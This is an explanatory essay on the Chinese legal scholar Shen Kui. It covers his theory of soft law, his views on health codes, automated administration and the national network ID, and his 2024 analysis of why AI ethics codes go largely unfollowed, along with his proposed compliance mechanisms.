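# Shen Kui on Soft Law, Digital Government and AI Regulation in China

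## Shen Kui and his theory of soft law, to 2023

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University who works on administrative law, which governs what public authorities may do and how they must do it. He began studying law at the university in 1988, received his doctorate in 1998 and stayed on to teach. Peking University Law School's *Professor Shen Kui, Constitutional and Administrative Law* lists his fields as administrative law, the constitution, state compensation, human rights and risk governance. According to ChinaFile's *Shen Kui* (2020), he has been vice dean of the law school (2006 to 2014), president of the Soft Law Society of the China Behavior Law Association, and a member of a committee of legal counsel to the national drug regulator. He has also publicly pressed the authorities on legal issues. In May 2003 he and four other scholars asked the Standing Committee of the National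 People's Congress, China's legislature, to investigate the death of Sun Zhigang, a young man beaten in custody in Guangzhou after police detained him for lacking a residence permit. In December 2009 he and four Peking University colleagues asked the same body to review the national regulations on demolishing urban housing. In April 2020 he wrote in English, for *The Regulatory Review*, about the legal gaps behind the delayed response to Covid-19 in Wuhan.

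### Soft law, hard law and the tests of administrative law

Shen came to artificial intelligence through his earlier interest in soft law (软法). Soft law consists of rules of conduct that their makers want people generally to follow, but that are not backed by enforceable sanctions. Ethics codes, guidelines and industry pledges are the usual examples. Hard law (硬法) consists of rules that the state can compel people to follow, directly or as a last resort. For example, the authorities may close a clinic that operates without a licence, but a clinic that ignores its profession's guideline on how to break bad news to patients risks only complaints and a poor reputation.

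The term "soft law" reached China from international law. In *略论国际经济软法与建立国际经济新秩序的斗争*, an article on the struggle for a new international economic order, Li Zerui (1983) explained soft law to Chinese readers as the resolutions, recommendations and declarations of international bodies that have no power to legislate. The drafters of these texts favoured words like "should" and "as far as possible". A state that departed from such a text did nothing unlawful and could be held to it only by pressure, chiefly from public opinion. Li thought soft law was transitional and might later become hard law.

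In China, the idea of soft law conflicted with the dominant definition of law. Luo Pengxing (2008), in *软法*, summarised the Marxist legal theory that dominated Chinese scholarship as holding that law is the will of the ruling class, expressed in rules that the state makes or recognises and enforces with its coercive power. Under this definition, soft law is not law, and its study can be left to political scientists.

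The label matters particularly to administrative lawyers because administrative law applies three broad tests when a public authority restricts what someone may do. First, the legislature must have given the authority the power by statute. Second, the restriction must be proportionate, meaning that it serves its purpose, no milder measure would serve as well, and the harm it does not outweigh the gain. Third, the procedure must be fair, so that the person affected learns what the authority intends and why, and can answer before it decides. An inspector who shuts a restaurant over one mislabelled jar may well have the statutory power to do so, but would still fail the proportionality test because an order to relabel the jar would be enough.

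Officials can avoid formal legal procedure by issuing "guidance" instead of an order. Wang Ruixue (2020), in *公共治理视野下的软法工具* (Soft-Law Tools from the Perspective of Public Governance), warns that such informal measures may, as a result, conceal more arbitrary intrusions on people's rights. Whether a rule is soft therefore affects what protection people have against it.

### Luo Haocai and Song Gongde on why people obey

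The soft-law theory that Shen adopted and later narrowed came largely from Luo Haocai (罗豪才), a former vice president of the Supreme People's Court and one of the founders of administrative law scholarship in the People's Republic. Luo was honorary director of the Peking University centre for public law to which Shen belonged. The centre's 2015 teaching guide, *公法与公共治理方向*, lists a Soft Law Research Centre among its subsidiary bodies. In 2009 Luo and Song Gongde (宋功德), a professor at the Chinese Academy of Governance, published *Soft Law Is Also Law* (软法亦法), which Shen has called the major work of Chinese soft-law studies.

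The book attacks what Luo and Song call the "state control" paradigm of law. Hein's *Soft Law Governance*, the publisher's brochure for the 2013 English translation, lists tables and figures in the book that compare the proportions of soft and hard norms in eight domains, including market oversight, public finance and urban development. Luo and Song wanted to show that much of governing already relied on rules without state enforcement, and that a definition of law that excluded these rules described only part of the legal order.

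Luo and Song base their argument about definition on an account of why people obey rules, which Shen (2024) sets out and then builds on in *论软法的实施机制* (On the Implementation Mechanisms of Soft Law), a study of AI ethics codes. They find six reasons: people follow the crowd out of habit, accept the rule and comply willingly, respond to an incentive, yield to diffuse social pressure such as public opinion, yield to pressure from an organisation, or fear that the state will use force. A restaurant owner, for example, may keep her kitchen spotless because every kitchen in the street is clean, because she thinks diners deserve it, because a good hygiene rating brings in custom, because reviewers would criticise her harshly if she didn't, because her trade association presses its members to do so, or because the city can fine her.

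From this Luo and Song derive four ways in which law takes effect: voluntary obedience, habitual obedience, obedience under social coercion and obedience under state coercion. They reduce these to "self-discipline" and "public coercion", and include both in a new definition of law that covers both soft and hard rules. They accept that a legal system needs state force, but argue that obedience does not necessarily depend on it, so state enforcement cannot be the test of what counts as law.

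It is doubtful whether soft law can be defined as law because people obey it. People keep promises and stand in queues for several of the same six reasons, and few lawyers would call queuing a form of law. Wang, who writes in Luo's tradition, answers that soft law is still government by rules, which someone has designed and others can examine and apply, and that this distinguishes it from morality and sentiment. This definition is narrower but still covers many house rules and club by-laws. Shen's own work dealt with this boundary of the concept.

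### Persuasion as the ground of validity

Shen was defending soft law well before he wrote about AI. In a 2014 article, he drew on the communicative theory of law. Wang cites the article for the claim that sustained communication and rational persuasion can lead people to follow norms voluntarily, without the threat of severe sanctions. In 2015 he applied soft law to risk communication, the exchange between authorities and the public about hazards such as unsafe food. By 2020 he had turned to digital technology, with an article titled *Data Governance and Soft Law* (数据治理与软法).

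In 2022 he asked in *On the Validity and Persuasiveness of Soft Law* (论软法的有效性与说服力) how a rule can bind anyone if nothing happens to those who break it. His answer depends on distinguishing validity (有效性), meaning that a rule ought to be followed, from actual effect (实效), meaning that people do follow it. A rule can have one without the other, since validity is a matter of norms and actual effect is a matter of fact. For example, a speed limit remains valid even though motorists ignore it every day.

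In Shen's account, soft law binds through persuasion rather than sanctions. It proposes a better "public good" (公善 or 公共善), meaning a better state of affairs for the community, and people who recognise that good have a reason to do their part in it. Shen requires that the rule not conflict with hard law or its principles and spirit, and that it roughly match what society, within a certain range, understands and expects a better public good to be. A rule that meets both conditions has its own validity, not derived from any statute.

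Beyond that threshold, a rule's persuasive force grows with its maker's authority, how far people recognise the good it aims at, and how much consultation and communication went into making it. For example, a respected standards body might draft a code on face recognition in shops through a year of meetings with retailers, engineers and consumer groups, while a camera vendor posts an identical code on its website. Neither code could be enforced with fines. On Shen's view, both may be valid, but shopkeepers would have a stronger reason to follow the first.

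The second condition is the loose one, because "roughly" and "within a certain range" leave it unclear whose expectations count. On many questions about new technology, a society also has no settled expectations. A code that favours openness and a code that favours privacy could each match the expectations of some part of the public. Shen's grading of persuasive force helps somewhat, since it gives grounds for preferring the code that was more widely consulted on, but it does not determine which of the two conflicting codes a firm ought to obey.

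Scholars of European Union law have also turned to persuasion. *Persuasive rather than ‘binding’ EU soft law* (2022), a study of the European Commission's soft-law instruments in times of crisis, starts from the premise that good arguments make such instruments effective because they persuade addressees and so improve compliance. Shen, by contrast, treats persuasion primarily as the reason why soft law ought to be obeyed, and he is sceptical about how much obedience it produces.

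Shen applies this scepticism to Luo and Song's six reasons. He rules out fear of the state, since it applies only to hard law. Following the crowd cannot explain how a new code gets started, because it requires that others already follow the code. Willing acceptance is real but weak, because obeying a soft rule, unlike obeying a statute, escapes no penalty and may bring costs that a less scrupulous competitor avoids. This leaves incentives, social pressure and pressure from organisations. Shen thinks even this list may be incomplete, since Luo and Song were discussing law in general and offered few examples of soft law in practice. He thinks it is too idealistic to expect a proposed rule to win general observance on its merits alone.

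He qualifies this separation of norm and fact, because the ordinary definition of soft law already implies some effect, and a rule with neither actual effect nor the attributes of hard law hardly deserves the name. A newly published code may therefore meet both conditions of validity but still be only a proposal for soft law. It becomes soft law in the full sense only when enough people act on it.

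### Why "autonomy" and "state coercion" draw the line badly

Shen (2023), in *自治、国家强制与软法* (Autonomy, State Coercion and Soft Law), challenged the two tests that the dominant Chinese theory used to identify soft law. Every rule that a non-state body makes for itself counts as soft law under the autonomy test, and any flexible provision in state legislation that carries no sanction counts under the state coercion test. Together the tests produce a very large category, from the by-laws of a chess club to clauses in a national statute that only encourage certain conduct.

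Shen objects to the first test on the ground that autonomy does not exclude state coercion. Where the state has a legitimate monopoly on violence, an organisation's power to govern itself contains no separate "social coercion". A trade association can vote to fine a member, but it cannot collect the fine by force. Many rules that organisations make for themselves are valid because a higher norm of the legal order authorises them, and state coercion ultimately guarantees their observance. The argument undercuts one of Luo and Song's four headings, obedience under social coercion, at least if that phrase means a power to compel. Organisations do exert pressure, as Shen's later work accepts, but a member who accepts the consequences can withstand it.

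The second test fails because it looks only for explicit coercion. State coercion may also be indirect, applying even when the rule itself mentions no penalty. To show that a rule is soft, one has to follow the chain of authority upwards and ask what would happen if a person refused to comply.

Two Chinese rules illustrate the difference this makes, though Shen does not pair them himself. The Lawyers Law requires practising lawyers to join their local lawyers' association and empowers the association to make disciplinary rules and punish members under them. In 2019 the China AI industry alliance, a body of companies and institutes, published a self-discipline pledge for the AI industry (人工智能行业自律公约). It released a draft for comment in May and, by August, a final version with an invitation to sign.

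By the test of autonomy, the lawyers' disciplinary rules and the AI pledge are both soft law, because an association wrote each of them. Under Shen's analysis, only the pledge is. A lawyer who rejects the association's authority cannot resign and keep practising, because membership is required by statute, so the disciplinary committee's power rests indirectly on the state. An AI company can decline the pledge and go on selling its products. If it signs, it is held to its word only by the pledge's persuasive force and by what customers, staff and peers may think of a company that breaks it. A suspended lawyer would therefore have good grounds to demand a statutory basis, a proportionate penalty and a fair hearing from the association, as administrative law requires of officials. Classifying the disciplinary rules as soft law would obscure that claim.

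The disciplinary rule is hard law if hard law includes everything that the state can compel as a last resort. If the term covers only rules that the state itself makes and directly enforces, the disciplinary rule falls somewhere in between, and Shen does conclude that some norms are neither soft law nor hard law. He can do so because he rejects both old tests, which defined soft law as rules "not made by the state" or "without a sanction" and so made every rule either soft or hard. Under his account, soft law needs a persuasive validity of its own and state backing can be near or remote, so a rule may be neither. His 2024 remark about rules without effect suggests that an ethics code that carries no sanction and that nobody follows may also belong in between. The AI pledge could end up there too if its signatories forgot it.

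### The case for a broader concept

Luo's school defined soft law broadly, partly for descriptive reasons. He Donghang, in *软法”在推动农村林权制度改革实施中的功能和作用*, an essay on the reform of collective forest rights in the countryside, found soft law in the different ways that localities carried out central policy. The field was full of disputes that a study centred on the courts would have missed. The legal historian Ma Xiaohong (2017), in *软法”定义*, used the thesis that soft law is also law to reinterpret imperial China, where ritual propriety (礼) governed families, communities and the court alongside the penal codes. Ma holds that a society first forms its consensus about law through soft law that grows from below. A narrow definition based on state backing would have been of little use to either scholar.

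There is also a normative reason, which challenges Shen more seriously. Luo held that soft law can be good when it grows out of wide democratic consultation and expresses a public will, but that it can also degenerate. It must therefore stay beneath the constitution and within a frame of hard law that protects basic rights and reserves certain matters to statute. On this view, calling a rule "law" brings it under legal discipline. Wang extends this idea from rules to methods of governing, under the motto "less coercion, more consultation, higher freedom". She points to measures that damage a person's reputation or bar them from an activity, some of which deter more than ordinary penalties do. She wants both governments and private bodies to use these measures sparingly, whatever their legal form.

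Shen's narrower concept can accommodate much of this, since his first condition already denies validity to a soft rule that violates the principles of hard law. It also provides a way to tell when an apparently private rule has the state behind it, which the broad concept lacks. But it does not cover rules that are neither soft nor hard, as the older, broad concept easily did, so the question of which discipline applies to those rules remains open.

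No one appears to have responded directly to the 2022 and 2023 articles. The most relevant published criticism predates both. Zhang Yan (2016), in *軟法與常態化的國家治理* (Soft Law and the Normalised State Governance), argued that the Chinese literature confuses the validity of a norm with its binding force, and the regularity of law with its coerciveness. Shen partly answers the second criticism by analysing coercion more carefully than his predecessors did. The first still partly applies to him, because he explains the validity of soft law as a persuasive binding force. Zhang located the core of soft law in regularity, meaning what has become normal practice as new norms replace old ones. That would put the emphasis on what people actually do, much as Shen's remark about ineffective rules does.

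## Health codes, automated decisions and the national network ID, 2020 to 2025

Shen judges whether a rule is soft by asking what would happen to a person who refused to comply. The same question applies to software. From 2020, Chinese authorities built digital systems that could keep people at home or change how they proved their identity online. Shen wrote an article on the social credit system and commented on the national network ID. But there is no known article by him on the legality of health codes, or on automated administration (自动化行政), meaning official decisions made wholly or partly by software.

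### Health codes and the Zhengzhou depositors

Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, introduced the first health code on 11 February 2020. Many people were staying indoors that month, and some needed passes that limited how many times they could leave their housing compounds. China Europe International Business School's *国家版“健康码”助力分类有序复工复产* (2020) describes how the province developed the code with the payment app Alipay, the workplace app DingTalk and Alibaba Cloud. Residents and people arriving in the city applied through Alipay and received a green, yellow or red code. People with a green code could move about if they showed it. Those with a yellow or red code had to isolate and report their health through the app until they qualified for a green one.

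Zhao (2022), in *China's Health Code*, reports that a yellow code usually meant seven days of home quarantine and a red code fourteen, with some local variation. A worker who returned to Hangzhou and received a yellow code could therefore lose a week's work, even if she felt well and her employer wanted her back. The codes replaced paper health declarations and printed permits.

It is unclear what kind of official act a health code's colour is. If it only informs people about a risk, there may be no decision for a court to review. If it restricts a person's movement, it needs a basis in statute, and the person needs a way to challenge it. Shen wrote in 2020 about the delayed response to Covid-19 in Wuhan, but it is not known whether he has answered these questions about the codes.

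*社会信用体系建设的法治之道* (The Rule-of-Law Path for Building the Social Credit System) is the closest guide to his thinking. The social credit system is a government programme that penalises people and organisations for untrustworthy conduct, such as failing to meet legal obligations. It expanded quickly after the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for it in 2014. Shen observes that its declared aim is to make people more honest, but that it also serves to strengthen enforcement of the law. Public bodies at many levels wrote their own credit rules, under a policy that someone who breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere.

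Shen accepts that the system can do some good, within limits, but he finds that many of its penalties violate basic rule-of-law principles. He lists lawful administration, respect for human rights, proportionality, fairness and the ban on improper linkage (不当联结禁止). This ban stops an authority from penalising someone in one matter for conduct in an unrelated one. For example, a city may cut off water to a household that never pays its water bill, but it may not refuse to renew the householder's driving licence over the same debt.

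He proposes controls on who may create penalties for untrustworthiness, and wants credit rules to conform to the general principles of law. He also wants people to be able to have the rules and their application reviewed, and to obtain a remedy. He expects this to be difficult because the legal order meant to constrain the credit system is still being developed.

These principles apply to a well-known abuse of the health codes, though Shen does not make the connection himself. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, gave red codes to depositors who could not withdraw their money from several rural banks in the province. The codes made it hard for them to come to the city and demand their savings back.

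Giving depositors red codes was a clear case of improper linkage, because it used a measure against infection in a dispute about bank deposits. It also failed the test of lawful administration, since the power to isolate people who may carry a virus does not cover isolating people because they are owed money. It was disproportionate, because confining a healthy depositor does nothing to stop an epidemic, and unfair, because a traveller on the same train with no account at those banks would have kept a green code. Shen's demand for review also matters here, since a depositor stopped at a station needed to know who had changed the code and why, and needed it corrected that day rather than after months of litigation.

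Principles drawn from social credit penalties help less with ordinary disputes about health codes. If a code turns yellow because its holder's phone was near an infected person's, the link to health is proper, and the dispute is about whether the location data were accurate and whether seven days at home was too long.

The Zhengzhou case drew wide public attention. In *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究*, Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) analysed 9,328 Weibo posts about it to study how the public perceives algorithmic risk. The posts were largely negative, prominent commentators led the criticism, and attention was concentrated in the richer regions. Liang and Liu treat the case as one of automated discretion, and recommend clearer limits on algorithmic power and less moral hazard among the people to whom the state delegates it. Moral hazard explains the case better than automated discretion does, because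 the software worked as the officials intended.

### What the law requires of automated decisions

Traffic enforcement is the most familiar form of automated administration in China. According to Li Qing's *论自动化行政的正当性基础* (On the Basis of Legitimacy of Automated Administration), cameras and sensors detect violations and collect the evidence, and for some violations a platform also imposes the penalty. Traffic police introduced both practices on their own initiative, and legal rules confirmed them only afterwards.

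Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, as revised in 2021, regulates electronic monitoring but not automatic penalties. It requires an authority to follow laws and administrative regulations when it uses such monitoring, and to check a recording before using it as evidence. The authority must also promptly tell the person what violation it has recorded, and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond. For example, a driver photographed in a bus lane can explain that she was making way for an ambulance. For heavier penalties, such as a large fine or the loss of a licence, Article 63 adds a right to request a hearing.

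The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, applies to state bodies as well as companies. Under Article 24, anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions must keep those decisions transparent. If a decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation, and may refuse the decision if it was made by automated means alone. In *算法透明层次论*, a study of the levels of algorithmic transparency, An Jincheng (2023) criticises the article as too general. A list of the data a system used and a full account of how it weighed them could both pass as an explanation, but only the full account would let an applicant find the mistake that led to her being denied a benefit.

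Neither law settles which decisions an authority may hand over to software. Li's answer depends on whether the software goes beyond the powers the law has granted. If it does not, the authority may adopt it after an internal review. If it does, and it grants benefits in place of an official, the person concerned must consent. Software that imposes burdens in place of an official needs new authority from the legislation that created the power.

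Shen is not known to have proposed a comparable scheme. His article on social credit supports requiring, at a minimum, that a burden imposed by software have a legal basis and a proper connection to the person's conduct, and that the person be able to have it reviewed. The same requirements would apply if an official had made the decision. They leave open whether a human must decide before the burden takes effect, or whether it is enough for one to reconsider the case after a complaint.

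### The draft network ID of July 2024

Shen commented more directly on the network ID, mainly in remarks to the press. Every Chinese citizen has an 18-digit identity number. Under the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, people must use it to obtain most internet services, usually through a phone number registered to it. Platforms have had to verify users' identities, and some have used this duty as a reason to collect more data than they need.

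On 26 July 2024 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft measures for a state-run alternative. The draft defined a "network number" (网号), a string of letters and digits that corresponds to a person without openly revealing their identity. It also defined a "network certificate" (网证), a digital credential that carries the number and other identity information in concealed form. Applying was voluntary and open to anyone with a valid identity document. Children under fourteen needed a parent or guardian to consent and apply for them.

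Someone who wants to post on a forum, for instance, first registers in the government's app, which checks her details against the national population database. She then gives the forum her network certificate instead of her phone number. The forum learns that she is a verified person but does not learn her name. The draft barred the forum from demanding further identity details without a special reason. The state can still connect the certificate to her. According to an official note on the draft, the purpose was to limit the data that platforms collect in the name of real-name registration.

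Biometric Update's *China releases draft case for national digital ID* reports that Shen told the *South China Morning Post* a unified identity could simplify online transactions and reduce the misuse of personal information. He reasoned that "the fewer entities that collect actual personal identity information", the less often people would be asked for more information than necessary. BIIA's *China’s digital ID proposal sparks debate about privacy and security*, which reproduces a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, adds that he expected fewer leaks for the same reason.

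In an article on the WeChat account of Peking University's centre for constitutional and administrative law, as Biometric Update reports, Shen wrote that unified national monitoring programmes understandably make people nervous, and that fear of total surveillance could discourage them from speaking freely online. In his view, a lively digital economy and internet society depend on "a multi-centred system rather than centralized monopolies".

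He also doubted that the ID would stay voluntary. The draft encouraged authorities and platforms to promote it, and he told Caixin that such encouragement could make it mandatory in practice. His doubt matches his account of indirect state coercion. A user who refuses the network ID can join a forum only while it still accepts phone numbers, because the state's own real-name requirement prevents her from joining without identification.

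The argument about leaks is weaker than it looks, because having fewer databases leaves fewer places to attack but means a single breach can expose far more people. In 2022 hackers stole a very large amount of personal data that the Shanghai police had left exposed online. Shen's side could best reply that the state holds the population database anyway, so copies of the same details on many platforms only add to the danger. That is true of names and identity numbers, but not of any new record of which services a person logs in to.

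### The objections of Zhao Hong and Lao Dongyan

Zhao Hong (赵宏), a colleague of Shen's at Peking University Law School, rejected the assumption that data are safer with the state. She pointed out that state bodies also over-collect and misuse data, and that people find it harder to refuse an authority than a company. She also argued that once officials could easily trace what someone had done online, they could punish more people and bypass the safeguards that normally accompany punishment. *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate*, published by The East is Read, translates much of her argument.

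Her main objection, drawn from administrative law, was that requiring a certificate for an activity means regulating it by permission, which a public purpose alone does not justify. She feared that wide promotion would turn the network ID into a licence to use the internet and remove the anonymity that lets people with unpopular views speak in relative safety. Shen shared her worries about compulsion and free speech, but he gave the ID more credit for limiting what companies collect.

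Officials responded through Xinhua, the state news agency. Yu Rui, of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, said use was entirely voluntary and existing verification methods would remain. The service would collect only the information needed for verification, and would delete a user's information when she gave up her ID. These assurances do not address Zhao Hong's worry about promotion, which concerns what platforms and agencies will do once most of their users have the ID.

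Lao Dongyan (劳东燕), a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, was more hostile. "The real intention is to step up the control of individual expressions online," she wrote in a Weibo post that was later removed, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Proposed Digital ID System Stokes Fears of Overreach*. She argued that going online could become a privilege that requires permission. She also told Caixin that the ministries might be exceeding their authority, because no higher law provided a basis for the system.

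Xinhua cited three statutes in response to Lao's legal point. The Cybersecurity Law commits the state to a strategy for trusted online identity, the Personal Information Protection Law calls for public services that confirm identity online, and the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law supports the voluntary use of such a service. These provisions give a voluntary service a reasonable legal basis but offer much less support for a compulsory one, so Lao's objection would be considerably stronger if the ID became mandatory in practice, as Shen feared.

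Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, suggested to Bloomberg that the health codes might have made people more wary of the new ID. He still read the draft as a privacy measure, reasoning that Chinese privacy rules usually protect people from companies and other citizens rather than from the government. This distinction explains how Shen could both welcome and distrust the ID, since his reasons for welcoming it concern companies and his reservations mostly concern the state.

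South China Morning Post's *China’s censorship of voices critical of proposed cyberspace ID* also warned that a single ID could let the government order all platforms to block a user, whereas a user banned from one platform can normally still use the others. The column objected that the authorities were silencing critics during the public comment period. Zhao Hong's article disappeared from the Chinese internet. Biometric Update's *China’s online ID system may not be so bad, says analysis* reports that Weibo temporarily muted Lao and permanently banned Huang Yusheng, a Tsinghua philosopher who had called the ID unnecessary.

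### What changed in the final measures

The Ministry of Public Security approved the final measures in February 2025 and published them in May, and they took effect on 15 July. The ministry and the internet regulator had issued the draft. The ministries for civil affairs and for culture and tourism, the health commission and the broadcasting regulator joined them in issuing the final version. The draft named the railway and postal authorities among those who would promote the ID, but the corresponding list in the final text omits them. The final text also adds the Law on the Protection of Minors to the statutes cited as its basis.

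The draft described the number as corresponding "one to one" (一一对应) with a person's identity information, while the final text says only that it corresponds. This change may allow one person to hold several numbers. A ban across all platforms would still be possible, because the state could trace each number to the same person.

Shen was most concerned about whether the ID would remain voluntary. The measures keep it voluntary and forbid platforms to discriminate against people who verify themselves in other ways, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. If the authorities enforce the rule against discrimination, it blocks the most likely way for the ID to become compulsory in practice, which is for platforms to make life harder for users who decline it. The rule doesn't address his other concern, that verification would run through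 a single centre under the police.

According to China Media Project, the app had been downloaded 16 million times and had received 6 million applications for an ID when the final measures appeared. China has more than a billion internet users, so platforms could not yet have required the ID without losing most of their customers. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether the ID would stay voluntary once most people had one.

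## Why AI ethics codes are seldom followed, and Shen's remedies, 2024

Shen's 2024 article on soft law and AI ethics, published in the law journal 财经法学, is his fullest known text on AI. In it he describes an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字), in which governments, firms and researchers put a great deal of work into AI ethics codes but get little compliance.

Chinese bodies have written many AI ethics codes. In its 2017 plan for AI, the State Council called for ethical norms but didn't set any. In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several universities and an industry alliance issued the Beijing AI Principles, and a national expert committee followed in June with principles for "responsible AI". In September 2021 the same committee published a fuller set of norms, including fairness, privacy and human welfare, with further rules for those who manage, develop, supply and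 use AI.

### The evidence for a deficit

Shen begins with a survey of AI ethics codes. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them from after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all of them. The same principle could also have different requirements in different documents. Transparency, for example, could mean releasing source code or explaining a decision in plain language. The survey did not examine whether anyone followed the codes, and it included none from China.

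AlgorithmWatch, an organisation in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decisions, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of the more than 160 AI ethics guidelines it had compiled (Haas and Gießler, 2020, *In the realm of paper tigers*). Haas and Gießler also wrote that Facebook, Google and Twitter did not implement the guidelines of the engineers' association IEEE, to which many of their engineers belong, but did not explain how they had checked this. AlgorithmWatch stopped maintaining its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) at 173 guidelines, so the count describes the field before ChatGPT.

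The size of the problem also depends on what counts as enforcement. Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, a study of how China could improve its soft law on AI, cite an Arizona State University survey of 634 soft-law programmes. About 60 per cent listed no enforcement mechanism, compared with more than 90 per cent in AlgorithmWatch's inventory. Neither figure measures compliance, since firms may comply without an enforcement mechanism or fail to comply despite having one.

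Shen's third piece of evidence is an experiment reported in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018). The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and showed them the code. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any scenario, among either students or professionals.

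This result is weak evidence about AI codes. The ACM code covers computing in general, the participants only reported what they would do, and a larger sample might have revealed a difference. Shen argues that the result applies to AI codes because technical experts write most of them and rely on design to solve ethical problems. That makes engineers the right people to test, but a code with specific instructions about AI might still influence them more. McNamara and colleagues also cite several studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, as well as studies that found no effect.

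A code may also make no difference because people already comply. In one scenario, students chose between copying company data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Of the 29 who saw the code, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who did not see it, so the code had little room to improve compliance. The experiment measured how much a code adds to compliance, rather than the overall level of compliance that Shen's deficit concerns.

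Shen rejects the view that the codes' effect is close to zero, which he takes from Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a comparison of 22 guidelines. He points to progress on privacy, fairness and explainability, and to what Hagendorff calls "microethics", meaning ethical work on specific technical problems. For example, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her colleagues designed a standard datasheet that records what a training dataset contains, how its makers collected it and what they intended it for. Microsoft, Google and IBM began trying it internally.

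Shen adds that persuasion takes time. The codes have already helped to spread the idea that AI developers have ethical duties, which he calls a "promotional effect" (推介实效). He distinguishes this from implementation, because a firm can endorse a principle for years without changing a product.

### Seven causes, and the case for keeping the codes

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It has signed a code that promises fairness, and an outside audit of whether the software treats men and women alike would cost 300,000 yuan. Shen gives seven reasons why AI ethics codes are seldom followed, and the first four explain most of the temptation to skip the audit. Nobody can enforce the code, and it is too abstract to define fairness for a ranking of applicants. Other codes overlap with it and define fairness differently. The company also has little to gain by complying, since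 a rival that skips the audit can charge less and launch sooner.

The fifth cause is what Shen calls the compliance paradox. Developers often need large amounts of data to build an ethical system, and they may have obtained that data unethically. His example is privacy-protecting techniques that were developed using data from intrusive apps and social media. The hiring company could face a similar problem if the auditor needed details about applicants that it had no good reason to collect.

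The last two causes concern society as a whole. Following Hagendorff, Shen draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that business, science and other social systems each operate on their own terms, so ethics can influence them only slightly. Ulrich Beck, another sociologist, compared ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. The final cause is determinism, the belief that AI's advance is inevitable and that people can only adapt to it. Shen finds this belief in most of the ethics codes and in the race between companies and between states.

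Shen calls the lack of enforcement the generally recognised root cause of the deficit, but later also calls determinism the root cause. The difference matters for his remedies. New rewards and pressures may work on a firm that ignores a code because it faces no consequences, but a government that believes it must win an AI race has a reason to avoid creating them.

Why, then, keep soft law at all? Shen gives five reasons:

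- It is quick to write and revise, whereas legislation falls behind the technology.
- It can fit many different uses of AI, from medical benefits to face recognition, which a single statute would struggle to do.
- It lets firms, regulators and researchers cooperate and experiment when nobody yet knows the best rule.
- A widely accepted code creates pressure to conform even without legal force.
- It can apply across borders. EU law also influences firms elsewhere, but it directly binds only those that operate in the EU market.

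These are good reasons for writing soft law, but they don't show that people will follow it. Some of them are also causes of the deficit, presented more favorably. Shen acknowledges that the variety that lets a code fit a particular technology also produces the overlap that confuses firms. The pressure to conform exists only where a code already has wide support, so it does little for a new one.

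### Six mechanisms and the price of an audit

Shen looks for ways to make compliance worthwhile. He draws on Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez of Arizona State University, who described nine indirect ways to enforce AI soft law. He also cites the political scientist Miriam Hartlapp, who found that the implementation of EU soft law depended on whether those implementing it stood to gain, rather than on its legitimacy. From this literature and his own examples, he derives six types of implementation mechanism (实施机制), arrangements that indirectly give people or firms a reason to follow soft law.

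| Mechanism | How it works | One of Shen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | A body keeps revising, promoting or monitoring codes | The AI Now Institute publishes critical reports on the industry |
| Pressure | The press, staff or monitors make non-compliance costly | Google dissolved a new AI ethics council in 2019 after thousands of employees protested |
| Incentives | Compliance brings customers, funding or lighter regulation | Public bodies buy only AI products that meet an ethics code |
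| Technical methods | Engineers follow a procedure for building ethics into a product | ECCOLA, a Finnish method, adds ethical questions to each stage of development |
| Benchmarks | Experts turn a general principle into requirements for one use | Robots that bathe, lift or monitor patients each raise different concerns |
| Interaction with hard law | Legislators, regulators or courts take up a soft rule | The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive |

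Invented figures can illustrate how the mechanisms could change the hiring company's decision. Without the mechanisms, the main benefit of the 300,000-yuan audit is a smaller risk of scandal. If a scandal would cost 2 million yuan and the audit makes one five percentage points less likely, that benefit is worth 100,000 yuan. Even a manager who believes in fairness would have to justify a net loss of 200,000 yuan.

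Now suppose that a benchmark specifies what to test, such as whether equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist at similar rates. Engineers follow a technical method for recording the necessary data as they work, which cuts the audit's cost to 250,000 yuan. An independent body certifies software that passes, and employers who value the certificate bring in 80,000 yuan of extra profit. This raises the audit's value to 180,000 yuan, still 70,000 less than it costs. If city governments then agree to buy only certified software, and the company expects 200,000 yuan of profit from their contracts, the audit is worth 130,000 yuan more than it costs.

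Shen considers purchasing the most direct incentive. Certificates and awards improve a firm's reputation but may not bring in enough money to cover the cost of compliance. He also suggests that regulators could supervise compliant firms more lightly. That would be risky if the certificate meant little, which is possible because a company that chooses and pays its own certifier has reason to pick a lenient one. Shen requires certifiers to be neutral but does not say who should fund them.

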